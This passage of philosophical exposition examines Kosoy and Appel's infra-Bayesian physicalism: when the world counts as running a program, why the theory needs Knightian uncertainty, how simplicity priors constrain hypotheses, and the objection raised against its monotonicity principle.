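Suppose a program returns either 0 or 1, and a lamp is on. Under one hypothesis, the lamp is on exactly when the program returns 1. If we change the output to 0 and leave the lamp on, we contradict this hypothesis, so the lamp's state determines the output and the world runs the program. Under another hypothesis, the lamp is on whatever the program returns. The same change is consistent with this hypothesis, so we don't have to conclude that the world runs the program.

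This test fails for an agent with ordinary probabilities. If she is certain that the program returns 1, she rules out 0 whatever the lamp does, so even a lamp that is always on seems to run the program. One of the pair explained to a reader that the answer to "is the universe running 2+2?" would then always be yes. The agent must have *Knightian uncertainty* about the output, considering a range of probabilities without settling on one.

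The theory is close to a precise version of the dependence reply. Its test is whether a physical state varies with a program's output, not whether the system carries out the program's steps. A predictor's written proof could therefore settle what the agent's program returns, and so could a twin running a different program that the agent knows to be equivalent.

Kosoy and Appel limit this dependence by letting the agent take responsibility for its action in a given situation only if the world really runs the earlier steps that led there. Otherwise the agent would also be responsible for copies with fake memories, and it couldn't learn anything without trusting its own memory.

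The theory still needs a mapping, because each hypothesis contains one. Someone could propose a hypothesis that uses an enormous table to link the agent's program to the depth of a river, and on that hypothesis the river would run the program. The agent can reject it because it is complicated, since Kosoy and Appel expect agents to favour simple hypotheses. Simplicity therefore limits hypotheses much as it limited translations, but here evidence can outweigh complexity. If the predictor's coded notes kept matching the agent's choices, the agent could come to accept a complicated hypothesis about the code.

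An agent can't always tell from the evidence which programs the world runs, however. If the program returns 1, both hypotheses about the lamp predict that it will be on, so she can't distinguish them by watching it, even though the lamp runs the program on only one of them. She can look at how the lamp responds to other inputs, as she would on a counterfactual account, or prefer the simpler hypothesis. MacAskill could reply that the agent's preference for simplicity doesn't show there is any fact about which hypothesis is right.

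Kosoy and Appel also assume that value belongs to computations, not to the physical processes that carry them out. This leads to a *monotonicity principle*, roughly that an agent can never prefer the world to run fewer computations. But most people would prefer the world not to run a computation that amounted to someone's suffering. In a later comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew required accepting something strange.
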